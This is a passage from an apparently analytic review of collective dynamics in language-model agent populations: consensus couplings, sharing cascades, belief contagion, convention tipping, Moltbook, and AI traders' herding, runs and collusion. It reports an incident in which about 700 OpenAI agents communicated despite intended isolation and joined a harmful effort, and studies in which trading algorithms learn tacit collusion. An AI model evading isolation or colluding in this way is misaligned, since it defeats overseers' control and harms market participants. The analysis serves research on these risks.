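A simpler explanation for Mistral's value than the one in the paper is that the calculation pools the normal runs, where |m| was about 1, with the swapped runs, where it was about 0.5. That difference alone gives |m| a variance of 0.0625 at every grid size, and multiplying by the number of agents produces an exponent of 2. On the largest grid, it would produce a peak of 64 to 77, close to the reported value of about 80. De Nobili attributes Mistral's value to ordinary random fluctuations, but those would give an exponent of zero.

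The couplings and leans come from individual updates, so they don't depend on this calculation. They support De Nobili's main conclusion that the agents agreed mostly because they shared a bias. For example, with K = 0.35 and h = 2.8, a Llama agent surrounded by four neighbours who say no would still say yes 94% of the time. As the temperature rises and the lean weakens, such a population passes through a smooth crossover, not a phase transition.

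De Nobili suggests using h/K to judge whether a consensus is reliable, and argues that agreement is meaningful evidence only when this ratio is about 1 or less. But a low ratio is not enough, because agents with strong coupling and no lean can all copy the same mistake.

### The couplings on one scale

The three papers use different forms of the logistic rule. De Marzo's coefficient equals the total coupling b, De Nobili's equals K, and El's equals 2K. The next table converts them. For De Marzo and colleagues, it lists the values at which each model crosses the unanimity threshold. For El and colleagues, K refers to friendly links, and b assumes an average of 3.5 neighbours, half of them friendly.

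| Study | Model | K per neighbour | Total b |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, 30 agents | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| | GPT-4o, 80 agents | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo, 1,000 agents | 0.003 | 3.5 |
| El and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 | 2.2–2.8 |
| | Gemma 3n | 0.5–0.6 | 1.0–1.7 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.9–1.0 | 1.5–2.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0–1.2 | 2.0–2.3 |
| De Nobili | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 1.4 |
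| | Mistral 7B | 0.1–0.2 | 0.4–0.8 |
| | Phi-4-mini | about 0 | about 0 |

The threshold is b = 1 in a well-mixed group, but K = 0.44, or b = 1.76, on a square grid. De Nobili's Llama agents would therefore be disordered on the grid even without their lean, with a correlation length of about 2.6 steps.

El's random networks have few short loops, so we can treat them roughly like the tree in the earlier section. In an infinite network of this kind with no leans, influence persists if 1.75 × (tanh K for friendly links + tanh K for unfriendly links) is above 1. The fitted values give 0.98 for Gemma on political questions and 1.2 to 1.7 in the other seven cases. This supports El's conclusion without relying on the peak.

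Taking the majority of five answers per round may be part of the reason. It reduces noise, which makes an agent respond more steeply to its neighbours. If the five answers are independent, the coupling near an even split is about 1.9 times that of a single answer. With single answers, the calculation above would give values from about 0.5 to 1.3, about half of them below 1. Repeated sampling is a common way to make a model more reliable, but it could also push a group across the critical point.

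### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't explain all of the difference between their results. After we allow for the five answers, El's friendly coupling for this model is about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with De Nobili's 0.35. The difference in lean probably matters more than this difference in coupling.

El and colleagues chose their questions to keep leans small. They asked each agent every candidate question eight times and kept the questions with the most varied answers, because agents with fixed opinions would have nothing to discuss. De Nobili's agents chose between "yes" and "no". De Marzo and colleagues had found such a strong preference for "yes" that randomly swapping the labels did not restore the usual response curve. They got much cleaner results with the labels "k" and "z". On a question with an obvious answer, El's agents might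 also have agreed mainly because of their leans.

The agents' backgrounds matter too. De Nobili's agents had identical leans, which push the group in one direction, while El's agents had different profiles, so their leans could partly cancel out.

El's agents also had more reason to follow their neighbours, because they read arguments and the prompt told them which sources they tended to agree with. Some of the measured coupling may therefore come from agents following the prompt. We can't tell how much each of these features contributes without an experiment that changes one at a time. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found that the choice of model substantially changed the course of debates even on comparable networks.

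"Temperature" also means different things in the two studies. El's T by definition weakens the coupling and the lean equally, whereas De Nobili's sampling temperature does not. De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial change in the response curve between sampling temperatures of 0.2 and 1. El's result therefore doesn't imply that raising the sampling temperature would take a group through a critical point.

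Neither study establishes a phase transition in the strict sense. El and colleagues used 32 agents in all their main runs, so they could not check whether the change sharpens as groups grow. De Nobili varied the group size, but the agents' leans were so strong that a transition was unlikely.

### Shared information or influence?

El's couplings could also be too high. The fitted lean is a formula with 16 coefficients, based on brief numerical summaries of the profile and the question. If a question makes all agents favour yes for a reason the formula doesn't capture, their agreement will appear in the fit as influence.

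Because the signs of the links were random, a missed common cause would raise the apparent pull of friendly and unfriendly neighbours by about the same amount. It could not explain why friendly neighbours pulled much harder than unfriendly ones for all four models, so the agents were influencing one another. But whether the group becomes ordered depends on the sum of the two pulls, which a common cause would inflate.

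The other studies have less of this problem. De Nobili's agents are identical and always face the same question, so the fit can represent their shared lean with a single number. De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless opinions whose names changed at random, so agents had little basis for agreement other than each other's choices.

El and colleagues leave experiments that alter links, messages or initial opinions to future work. The most direct test would be to choose at random which answers an agent reads. For each question, the experimenter would prepare equally good messages for both sides, then show an agent three for yes and one for no, or the reverse, regardless of its real neighbours' answers. Any difference in the agent's answers between the two cases would have to come from the messages. If the coupling measured this way matched the fitted one, the groups would be as close to the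 critical point as El's model implies. A much smaller value would mean that the agents had mostly been reacting to the same question rather than to each other.

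## Cascades and tipping points in networks of language-model agents

Most of the agents in the previous section could change their minds in either direction. Some cascades go only one way because agents can't undo their actions, such as forwarding a message. To predict such a cascade, we need to know how likely an agent is to act once a given number of its contacts have acted. Researchers can measure this by asking a model the same question many times.

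### When an agent shares a post

Baumann and Starnini built networks of 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, and studied how four short political posts spread. They told each agent that it was a social-media user trying to maximise engagement and that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, then asked it to answer yes or no to sharing it. If an agent declined, they asked it again each time another of those accounts shared the post.

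They measured the response by querying the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155. This took about two million queries per post.

In Watts's model, only the fraction of active contacts matters, but for these agents the number of contacts mattered too. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The number of sharers needed to make sharing more likely than not rose from about 6 for an agent with 20 contacts to about 15 for an agent with 152.

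Which post they saw made the most difference to agents with few contacts. When one of their three contacts had shared a post, agents shared the one on gun rights 82% of the time and the other three between 2% and 23% of the time.

### From single answers to a tipping point

An agent's chance of having shared grows with each sharer it sees. If it has a 10% chance of sharing after seeing one sharer, 20% after two and 30% after three, the chance that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Baumann and Starnini calculated this cumulative chance for every number of contacts and used it to predict the final size of a cascade.

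1. Let q be the chance that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link eventually shares the post.
2. That agent may be a seed, meaning that it shares the post at the start. If it isn't, each of its other contacts shares with probability q. This determines how many sharers it is likely to see, and therefore its own chance of sharing.
3. Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts gives a new value of q. Start from q = 0 and repeat until the value stops changing.

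With few seeds, q usually settles at a low value. As the number of seeds grows, this low resting point can disappear, and q then climbs to a much higher value. The well-mixed group with b = 1.5 jumped from 21% to 96% yes for the same reason.

The table gives the predicted share of seeds at which a cascade reaches half of all agents. In the network with hubs, most agents have three to five contacts and a few have more than a hundred.

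| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 20% | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 2% | over 30% | 21% | 13% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 23% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 82% | 1.6% | 6% | 4% |

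On the sparsest network, the first three posts have no tipping point, because their cascades grow smoothly with the number of seeds. In all the other cases in the table, cascade size jumps.

Baumann and Starnini then ran the full simulation, calling the language model for every decision. The cascades followed the prediction closely, although two posts spread slightly earlier than expected. This agreement is unsurprising because the agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so the measured response included everything that could affect their decisions.

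### How 1.6% of agents can reach 73%

For the gun-rights post on the sparsest network, a seed of about 1.6% is enough, according to the theory, to start a cascade that reaches about 73% of all agents, even though the branching ratio R is only 0.79.

Agents with two contacts always share when one contact has, and they contribute 0.27 to the ratio R. Agents with three contacts contribute 0.44. All other agents together contribute only 0.08, so agents with four contacts respond to a single sharer at most about 15% of the time, and they block most of the early chains.

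In a network of 1,000 agents, 1.6% is 16 seeds. If the chains they start never met, each seed would lead to about seven sharers including itself, and the cascade would end at a little over a tenth of the network. But by then some agents with four or more contacts have seen a second sharer, and many of them respond. Their responses expose others, and the effective branching ratio rises to 1. The cascade then spreads to 73% of the network, which is nearly all the agents it can reach, because only about 80% belong to the network's main connected part.

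Anyone who measured only R would have classed this population as safe, as with the ring of agents that each needed two active neighbours. Here the danger comes from many small chains meeting.

The 1.6% figure applies to a very large network. The smallest seed in the full simulations was 2%, and the average cascade reached half of the 1,000 agents at a seed of about 3%. In a network this small, whether the first chains meet depends partly on chance.

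### Why one averaged curve fails

Measuring one response curve and applying it to every agent would take much less work. Baumann and Starnini tested this by averaging their curves over all the different numbers of contacts that occurred in each network. In the network with hubs, agents with at least ten contacts make up 11% of the population, but they carried 94% of the weight in this average because they account for most of the different numbers of contacts. Well-connected agents share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared, so the averaged curve made everyone too willing to share. It predicted that a seed of 1% or less would tip the network, whereas the full response predicted that this would take a seed of 4% to 13%.

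Weighting the curves by how many agents have each number of contacts reduced the average error by about a third but did not remove it. The error can also go the other way, as it did on the sparsest network. There, the averaged curve gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45% chance of sharing the gun-rights post instead of 82%, and so failed to predict the large cascade. No correction based on the network alone could fix both errors.

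This is a problem for experiments in well-mixed groups, which measure the response of agents that see everyone. When Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of one with 155 contacts, the prediction depended on how they applied it. Every post took over every network from a seed of 0.5% when they matched agents by the fraction of their contacts who had shared it, but posts hardly spread at all when they matched by the number who had.

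Small errors in the response matter most near a tipping point, because the network multiplies them by 1/(1 − R), where R is measured at the current size of the cascade. Whether a borderline post will spread is therefore the hardest thing to predict. The study also covers only one small model and one prompt, and rewording a post might change the response.

### Adopting a claim and keeping it

Banerjee and Moghaddas (October 2026) studied claims that agents can abandon as well as adopt in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They asked models whether to accept a statement about the next day's temperature in Boston after k of 10 peers had accepted it. The chance of adoption followed an S-curve as k rose, with a midpoint that depended on the claim, the source and the agent's described character. A plausible claim needed the support of three peers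 if they were experts and more than nine if they were unreliable. Agents described as sceptical never accepted it, while credulous ones accepted it after one peer had.

They then placed 30 agents on a network and made the temperature in the claim gradually less plausible. Plausible claims spread to everyone and implausible ones to few. At intermediate plausibility, the same claim under the same conditions sometimes spread to most of the population and sometimes stayed with a minority. We would expect this near a tipping point, but they did not vary the population size, so we don't know whether the change becomes sharper as populations grow.

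Researchers tested for hysteresis by adding agents that never abandon a claim, raising their share from zero and then lowering it again. The claim needed considerable support to take over, but once every agent had accepted it, they all kept it, even after the last permanent supporter was removed. The gap between the results as the share rose and as it fell was almost four times as large for an implausible claim as for a plausible one.

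The prompts may have produced part of this result. They described the standard agent as someone who tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, unless it is clearly false, so agents that produce an S-curve are partly following instructions. The agents also saw no rival claim and no evidence against the first one. The experiment shows that the belief survives the loss of its original supporters, but it didn't test whether the belief would survive a correction.

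The simulation also converts the share of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, so an agent with two believers among four neighbours reads that five of its ten peers agree. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that agents may respond differently to "two of four" and "five of ten".

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5 3B, and a repeat with Mistral 7B gave similar results. Both models are very small by the standards of late 2026.

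### Clustering can help or hinder

Clustering helped complex contagion spread on the ring described earlier, and Banerjee and Moghaddas found that it also helped a borderline claim spread. The claim reached 67% of agents on average in a strongly clustered network and 43% in a more random one with the same number of links. With Mistral, the figures were 83% and 65%.

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, found the opposite in a game with two rival options. Thirty-six agents had to agree on red or blue to earn anything. Half earned more if the group chose red, and the other half earned more if it chose blue. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached consensus in 129 of 180 games, but on a network of nine tight groups of four, they reached it only when they could send messages.

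The two results are compatible. Clustering gives a single new claim the repeated support it needs to spread among undecided agents, but when two options compete, the same local support can keep neighbouring groups on different sides.

### How many committed agents can overturn a convention?

Critical mass is the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established collective state. We can calculate it for a well-mixed group that follows the logistic rule without a lean. If a share c of the agents always say yes, the average opinion satisfies

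m = c + (1 − c) × tanh(bm)

A large group that starts with most agents at no stays that way until c reaches about 3% at b = 1.2, 9% at b = 1.5, 16% at b = 2 and 24% at b = 3. Stronger conformity makes a convention harder to overturn and the eventual change larger.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (October 2026) measured critical masses for simulated agents on networks. In their game, two linked agents each say one of two words, such as "he" and "she", and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. Calling a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they used tables showing how often each of four models chooses each word for every possible set of memories. This let them simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

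To find the critical mass, they started with 10,000 agents that had all settled on one word. They then made some agents always say the other word and looked for the smallest share that converted the population in at least half of the runs. On a network with hubs, the median share was 3% when these committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were at random positions and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

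These three figures differ because well-connected agents take part in more interactions. We can calculate how many from the network's distribution of contacts. The best-connected 3% of agents fill about 16% of all places in interactions, and so do the least-connected 35%. On a more even network, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%, and each corresponds to about 13% of the places. The share of interactions that committed agents take part in therefore seems to matter more than their share of the population. An attacker who can make agents much more active than the rest would need only a few of them.

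Individual cases differed greatly from the medians. Llama 3.1 70B populations could not sustain agreement on "her" or "short" even with no committed agents. In 27 other cases, at least 95% of the population had to be committed. Models also differed in how the network affected them. For the word that Phi-4 preferred, the critical mass of randomly placed committed agents fell from 29% in a well-mixed population to 13% when every agent had four contacts. For Llama, it rose from 24% to 31%.

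The structure of the network can change which word becomes the convention. In well-mixed populations of GPT-4o agents, "she" nearly always beat "he". When each agent had four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. A test on a small, well-mixed group would have predicted the wrong convention for most of these runs.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found critical masses between 2% and 67% in well-mixed populations, depending on the model. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found a critical mass of 25% in experiments with groups of people. The human figure is well inside the range for AI agents, so these studies don't show that AI populations are generally easier or harder to tip than human ones. The human figure also comes from one kind of experiment, and people might vary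 as much as the models if researchers tried as many words and networks.

### Two very small experiments

In July 2026, Niu and colleagues tested whether errors spread to more agents when a network has more links. They gave one of six Grok 4.3 agents a false claim and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average number who did rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five.

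The experiment's design explains why exactly one-third of neighbours adopted the claim each time. The prompt rated the false report as 80% reliable and gave each of the six agents a private source rated between 74% and 90%. The model always followed the higher rating, and two of the six private sources were rated below 80%. The experiment confirms that exposing more agents produces more errors if each exposure is equally persuasive, but it does not measure how persuasive errors normally are. Niu and colleagues call it a controlled test of instruction-following.

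It also shows that a branching ratio is a poor predictor of continued spread in such a small group. With five neighbours, the first error caused 1.67 others on average, well above the threshold of 1, but the spread then stopped because every agent had already received the claim.

In *Contagion Networks* (June 2026), Liu claimed to have found a cascade threshold among three agents that judged one another's answers. Liu measured how far each agent's preferred way of reasoning moved after 20 rounds of evaluation by another agent, and put the results in a matrix. The matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) was about 1.3 to 1.5, above Liu's cascade threshold of 1.

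But Liu's matrix has ones on its diagonal, so even slight influence among all three agents puts the spectral radius above 1. If each agent shifted each of the others by just 1%, it would be 1.02. Without the diagonal, the values are about 0.3 to 0.5. These still measure changes in preference rather than further events, so they aren't branching ratios. Liu acknowledges the problem with the diagonal and argues that the amount above 1 is what matters.

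A control experiment also suggests a common cause. When Liu gave all three agents the same neutral instructions instead of different preferences, the radius rose from 1.30 to 1.50. Liu attributes the rise to tendencies shared by copies of the same model, which could make the agents drift in the same direction without influencing one another.

### Outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has the largest public record of agents interacting. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4 million posts and 20 million comments from 185,000 active agents up to early October. As on human sites, a few posts attracted most of the discussion, and interest in a post faded quickly. However, spam bots wrote about half of the stored comments, which the analysis excluded, and the number of agents active each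 week fell to less than a tenth of its early peak of 124,000.

The shape of Moltbook discussions is evidence against one kind of criticality. If replies triggered further replies with a branching ratio of 1, a discussion with four times as many comments would typically be twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook, such a discussion was about 4.6 times as wide but only 15% deeper, because most comments replied directly to the original post. This analysis covers only discussions with fewer than 100 comments, so the largest ones might have behaved differently.

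De Marzo and colleagues write that there is "no epidemic threshold" for information on Moltbook, so misinformation could reach everyone through hubs. They infer this from the very uneven distribution of connections and did not measure any spread. The theorem they rely on applies to simple contagion, where a single contact can be enough to pass something on, in very large networks. Baumann and Starnini's agents rarely responded when only one of their many contacts was sharing, and a cascade in their network with hubs needed at least 4% of agents to start as sharers.

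Emotional tone also spreads weakly. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found that negative posts on Moltbook drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. But only 30% of replies to negative messages were negative, compared with 20% of all comments. A negative post drew 1.5 comments on average, so it led directly to about half a negative comment. Comments drew only about 0.13 replies each, so chains of negative replies soon ended. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that early hostile posts made later replies in the same discussion more hostile, although agents rarely escalated a conflict.

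Some apparent influence on the site is sorting. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, found that posts within many specialised forums became more alike over time, but long-term agents did not change their language. New agents tended to choose forums that already suited them, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other in July 2026, although the company had meant to isolate them, and about 700 took part in a harmful joint effort.

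Neither Moltbook nor this incident establishes a phase transition. Nobody has varied how strongly Moltbook's agents influence one another and observed a sudden change in the whole population. In the July incident, we can't tell from the number of participants how many would have acted the same way without messages. If most would have, a shared disposition explains more of the outcome than influence does. If hardly any would have, influence was decisive, but we would still need to know whether slightly weaker communication would have made participation collapse or only reduced it a little.

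## AI traders: herding, runs and synchronised selling

Regulators worry that AI traders, which can influence one another through prices alone, will buy and sell together. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that AI agents could "amplify volatility in stress", according to Fast Company Middle East. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could either stabilise the financial system or make it riskier, depending on how the system responds.

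Warnings like these cover several mechanisms. AI traders might imitate one another, react alike because they use similar models or selling rules, or learn to collude. Evidence against one mechanism does little to rule out the others.

### A laboratory test of herding

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested for imitation by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals, replacing the people with language models.

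The traders deal in one asset, whose final value is either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the current price and all earlier trades. Each trader states in advance whether it would buy, sell or do nothing after a good signal and after a bad one. One randomly chosen trader then acts on its decision, and a market maker adjusts the price. Herding here means trading with the majority regardless of the private signal.

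In the simpler version of the game, the price already reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders do best to follow their own signals. In the other version, there may be no news about the asset. Traders who receive signals know there is news, but the market maker thinks news is unlikely and adjusts the price too little, so following the crowd can be profitable.

The table combines the original results with those Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June. The figures for language models are averages over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In the last column, the prompts also explained how to maximise profit.

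| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models | Language models with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler version: followed the private signal | 46% | 61% | – |
| Simpler version: herded | 5% | 0% | – |
| News uncertain: followed the private signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| News uncertain: herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| News uncertain: herding would have paid | 40% | 37% | 82% |

Without guidance, the models never herded, even when they should have. In the simpler version, they sometimes ignored their signals, but only to trade against the crowd. The averages combine very different results from individual models. In that version, Llama followed its signal 98% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 37% of the time, often because it acted on one signal and did nothing after the other.

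The models' written reasoning shows why they didn't herd when news was uncertain. In one case, after four buys, one sell and one round without a trade, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's accuracy to calculate that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. But a trader in this version knows that 95% of earlier decisions came from other informed traders, so three more buys than sells make a high value about 11.5 times as likely as a low one. A bad signal reduces those odds to about 5 to 1, which still makes the asset worth 83. The price was 62, so the agent should have bought after either signal.

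Guidance raised the agents' average expected payoff from 3.8 to 15.0. Hansen and Lee regard the guided agents as a stand-in for the fine-tuned agents that financial firms would probably use. Since firms have a strong incentive to seek the higher payoff, the low rate of herding may not last in practice.

The colours of the signals mattered too. The models followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the colours were reversed. In a quarter of the reversed cases, they bought on bad news and sold on good. If many copies of a model misread the same information, they could all trade in the wrong direction without any herding.

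### Independent signals and shared ones

The experiment also gives each agent an independent signal. Two agents that follow signals that are right 70% of the time trade in the same direction only 58% of the time. If they relied on one shared reading of the news, they would always trade in the same direction, even though each would still treat that reading as its own information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that shared behaviour among language models can keep part of their total trading from averaging out. Hansen and Lee say that they did not study this problem.

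Results from other laboratory markets are less reassuring. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders produced bubbles. During a bubble, their reasoning shifted from the asset's underlying value to chasing price rises. Prompts that warned against extrapolating recent prices made the bubbles much smaller. However, language models mostly traded near the underlying value in a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues, cited by Hansen and Lee.

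These findings can all be true. An agent that ignores the list of earlier trades may still react to a rising price, and the experiments differ in how much information agents have about the asset's value. The Federal Reserve results are good evidence that these models do not imitate by default, but they don't show how a market full of such agents would behave.

### A rush to redeem

When investors withdraw from a mutual fund, it may have to sell assets at a loss, which hurts those who stay. If enough investors expect others to leave, leaving becomes sensible, even though everyone would be better off if they all stayed. The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), by Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik and colleagues, describes simulations of this problem with two kinds of AI investor.

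The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much each action pays and adjusts the estimate after each experience. All the Q-learning investors ended up redeeming their shares, even when the fund's prospects were good enough that nobody needed to.

The cause is what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose staying invested has a 90% chance of paying 1.5 and a 10% chance of a default, which pays nothing, while redeeming always pays 1. Staying is then worth 1.35 on average. If an algorithm has learned this value and gives each new outcome a weight of 0.3, a single default lowers its estimate to 0.7 × 1.35, or about 0.95. That is less than 1, so the algorithm switches to redeeming. It then gets no data on what staying would have paid, so it can't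 correct its estimate unless it happens to try staying again.

In the fund, the mistake also affects other investors, because redemptions make staying less rewarding for them. Investors can all end up in this "lose-lose" outcome without any of them copying another.

The second kind of investor was a language model that reasoned from a description of the situation. These investors never redeemed when prospects were strong. At intermediate prospects, economic theory allows two stable outcomes, in which either everyone stays or everyone leaves. In this range, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some stayed and some left.

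Private, slightly inaccurate information about the fund made the models' beliefs more alike and led them to take the same action. It had no such effect on the Q-learning investors. Anand and colleagues present private information as a remedy for unpredictable behaviour, but it could still destabilise the fund if it led all the models to redeem.

The behaviour in these simulations comes from actual algorithms and language models, but the game's payoffs are assumptions. We therefore can't use the size of the rush to redeem to estimate how likely a run on a real fund is.

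### Collusion is not herding

Reinforcement learning can also lead traders to cooperate at other people's expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several speculators have information about an asset. If one trades heavily, the price moves and the others earn less, so they all earn more if each trades cautiously. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously without communicating.

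*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways the algorithms came to collude. When there was little random trading, they learned that an aggressive trade would push the price past a threshold and provoke aggressive trading by the others, which Goldstein calls "artificial intelligence". When there was a lot of random trading, a few bad experiences put them off aggressive strategies, which he calls "artificial stupidity". This second way resembles the hot stove effect, except that here the learning error increases the algorithms' profits. At intermediate levels of random trading, they did not collude.

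Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) covers later work in which the speculators could also plan ahead. When an asset's true value rose, they bought together and pushed the price above that value. Trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen, pushed it higher still. The speculators then sold to them, and the price fell back.

Such a plan is hard to keep to. Once a bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish one who deviated. Dou (2026) reports in the abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that the algorithms solved these problems with rules triggered by price, and that the algorithms settled on destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong.

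Herding traders follow the crowd because other people's trades seem informative or because they want to conform. Colluding speculators already have information, and cooperate because the joint strategy earns more over time. Better private information might reduce herding but would not stop collusion. Both can appear in trading records as a group of traders buying together and later selling together. Regulators usually look for communication or intent as proof of collusion, but Goldstein points out that algorithms may collude without either.

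Goldstein also argues that these experiments are unusually informative about real markets because algorithms, unlike people, don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. However, what they learn depends on the market they train in. The speculators learned their strategies, but the researchers programmed the trend-followers and limited how far other traders could bet against a bubble. Real trend-followers might stop following trends after losing money a few times.

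### A model of AI adoption that tips

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) study what happens as more institutions adopt AI. Their results come mainly from assumptions about a market with one risky asset, not from observing AI agents.

A share φ of institutions uses AI. Each of them receives an estimate of the asset's value that contains a shared error, with weight ρ, and an error of its own, with weight √(1 − ρ²). Human investors' errors are independent of one another. A wrong price also changes the asset's future value, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow:

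next value = current value + β × (price − current value)

plus ordinary growth and random news. The amount by which orders move the price is λ. Meng and Chen combine these quantities into

r = φρβ / λ

and conclude that the AI sector amplifies severe losses by 1/(1 − r). (The full formula adds a small term to λ that disappears in a large market.) In their model, λ falls as AI adoption grows, because the market maker can partly predict correlated orders. The ratio r therefore rises faster than adoption.

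Meng and Chen describe this as AI eroding market depth, which is a market's ability to absorb orders without large price changes. But they define λ as price impact, the inverse of depth, so a falling λ means a deeper market. It is also odd to divide by λ, because one sale causes another only by moving the price, which is why we multiplied by price impact in the fire-sale calculation for banks. Finally, λ is a price change per unit of orders, so r depends on the unit. Counting orders in lots of 100 shares instead of single shares would multiply λ by 100 and divide r by about 100.

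These problems also affect the main estimate, that AI amplifies severe losses by 18–54%. Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70 from the growing similarity of institutions' portfolios, which presupposes that AI caused the similarity. They set ρ at 0.60 because returns differed 36% less between pairs of AI-using institutions than between other pairs, and 1 − 0.6² is 0.64. They estimate β at 0.28 from how long gaps between prices and estimated values last, and acknowledge that this mixes feedback with ordinary learning by investors.

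The tipping point comes from a separate part of the model. An institution adopts AI if the benefit exceeds its cost of switching. The benefit rises with φ, partly because managers risk their jobs if they depart from what everyone else does and then perform badly. If G(x) is the share of institutions with switching costs below x, adoption settles where

φ = G(benefit at φ)

This has the same structure as the random-field Ising model, with switching costs in place of dispositions. For example, suppose costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the benefit is c + φ, where c is career pressure. As c slowly rises, adoption climbs to 17%, then jumps to 99% when c passes 0.59.

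In the example, this change does not reverse at the same level of pressure. If c falls again, adoption stays high until c drops below 0.41. Between 0.41 and 0.59, both low and high adoption are stable, so the level of adoption depends on its history even if nobody loses any skill. This contradicts Meng and Chen's claim that the change would be fully reversible at the same level of pressure if people did not lose their skills while relying on AI. Loss of skill could widen the gap between the two thresholds.

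In their simulation of 500 institutions, the AI share rose along an S-curve from 10% to 40.5% over about 20 simulated years, well short of near-universal adoption. Of the remedies they tried, limiting how heavily institutions could rely on AI worked best, reducing volatility by 26%. Limiting the correlation of AI signals helped modestly. Slowing trading made matters worse because fast traders withdrew and slow ones didn't replace them.

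Meng and Chen also examined actual portfolios, using 99.5 million reported holdings. The average similarity between large institutions' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in 2016–22, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. They tried to separate AI's effect from other causes, such as index investing, but call the causal evidence suggestive. The holdings are reported quarterly, so they cannot show whether AI traders react to one another within a day. The paper's figures for trading within past crashes come from the model rather than market records.

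### Similar views and similar selling rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026) presents the most detailed model of AI-managed savings and gives a different account of the danger. It simulates clients whose agents form opinions about 20 stocks, choose a portfolio, check its risk and trade. The agents are programs that follow fixed rules, not language models, but some of the simulation's inputs come from measurements of real models and markets. Returns come from 33 years of data on US stocks.

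Each agent's opinion has a part common to all AI providers, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client. Let h be the client-specific share of the variation in opinions, q the common share of the rest, and H the concentration of providers (the sum of their squared market shares). A very large number of clients is then worth

n = 1 / ((1 − h) × (q + (1 − q)H))

independent investors. This is the earlier formula for correlated errors, with the correlation broken into its sources. With h = 0.4, q = 0.48 and the 0.66 concentration of consumer chatbot use in September 2026, n is 2.0. Perfectly equal competition among countless providers would raise it only to 3.5. The value of q comes from measurements of real models, but h is an assumption.

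In Kohli's model, this low independence causes little net selling of the whole market, because an agent that likes one stock sells others to buy it. Shared opinions move money between stocks and can crowd clients into the same ones.

Automatic selling rules do cause it. Half of the agents reduce their holdings of shares when recent volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve them after a loss of more than 15%. The result is much like a fire sale between banks. If price impact is proportional to the amount sold, the feedback ratio is

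κ = π × ε × α × λ/D

Here α is the share of the market that AI agents manage, π is the fraction of this money under a selling rule, ε is how much the rule sells for a given fall, and λ/D is how far sales move the price. An initial fall again grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), so α reaches its critical value when κ reaches 1.

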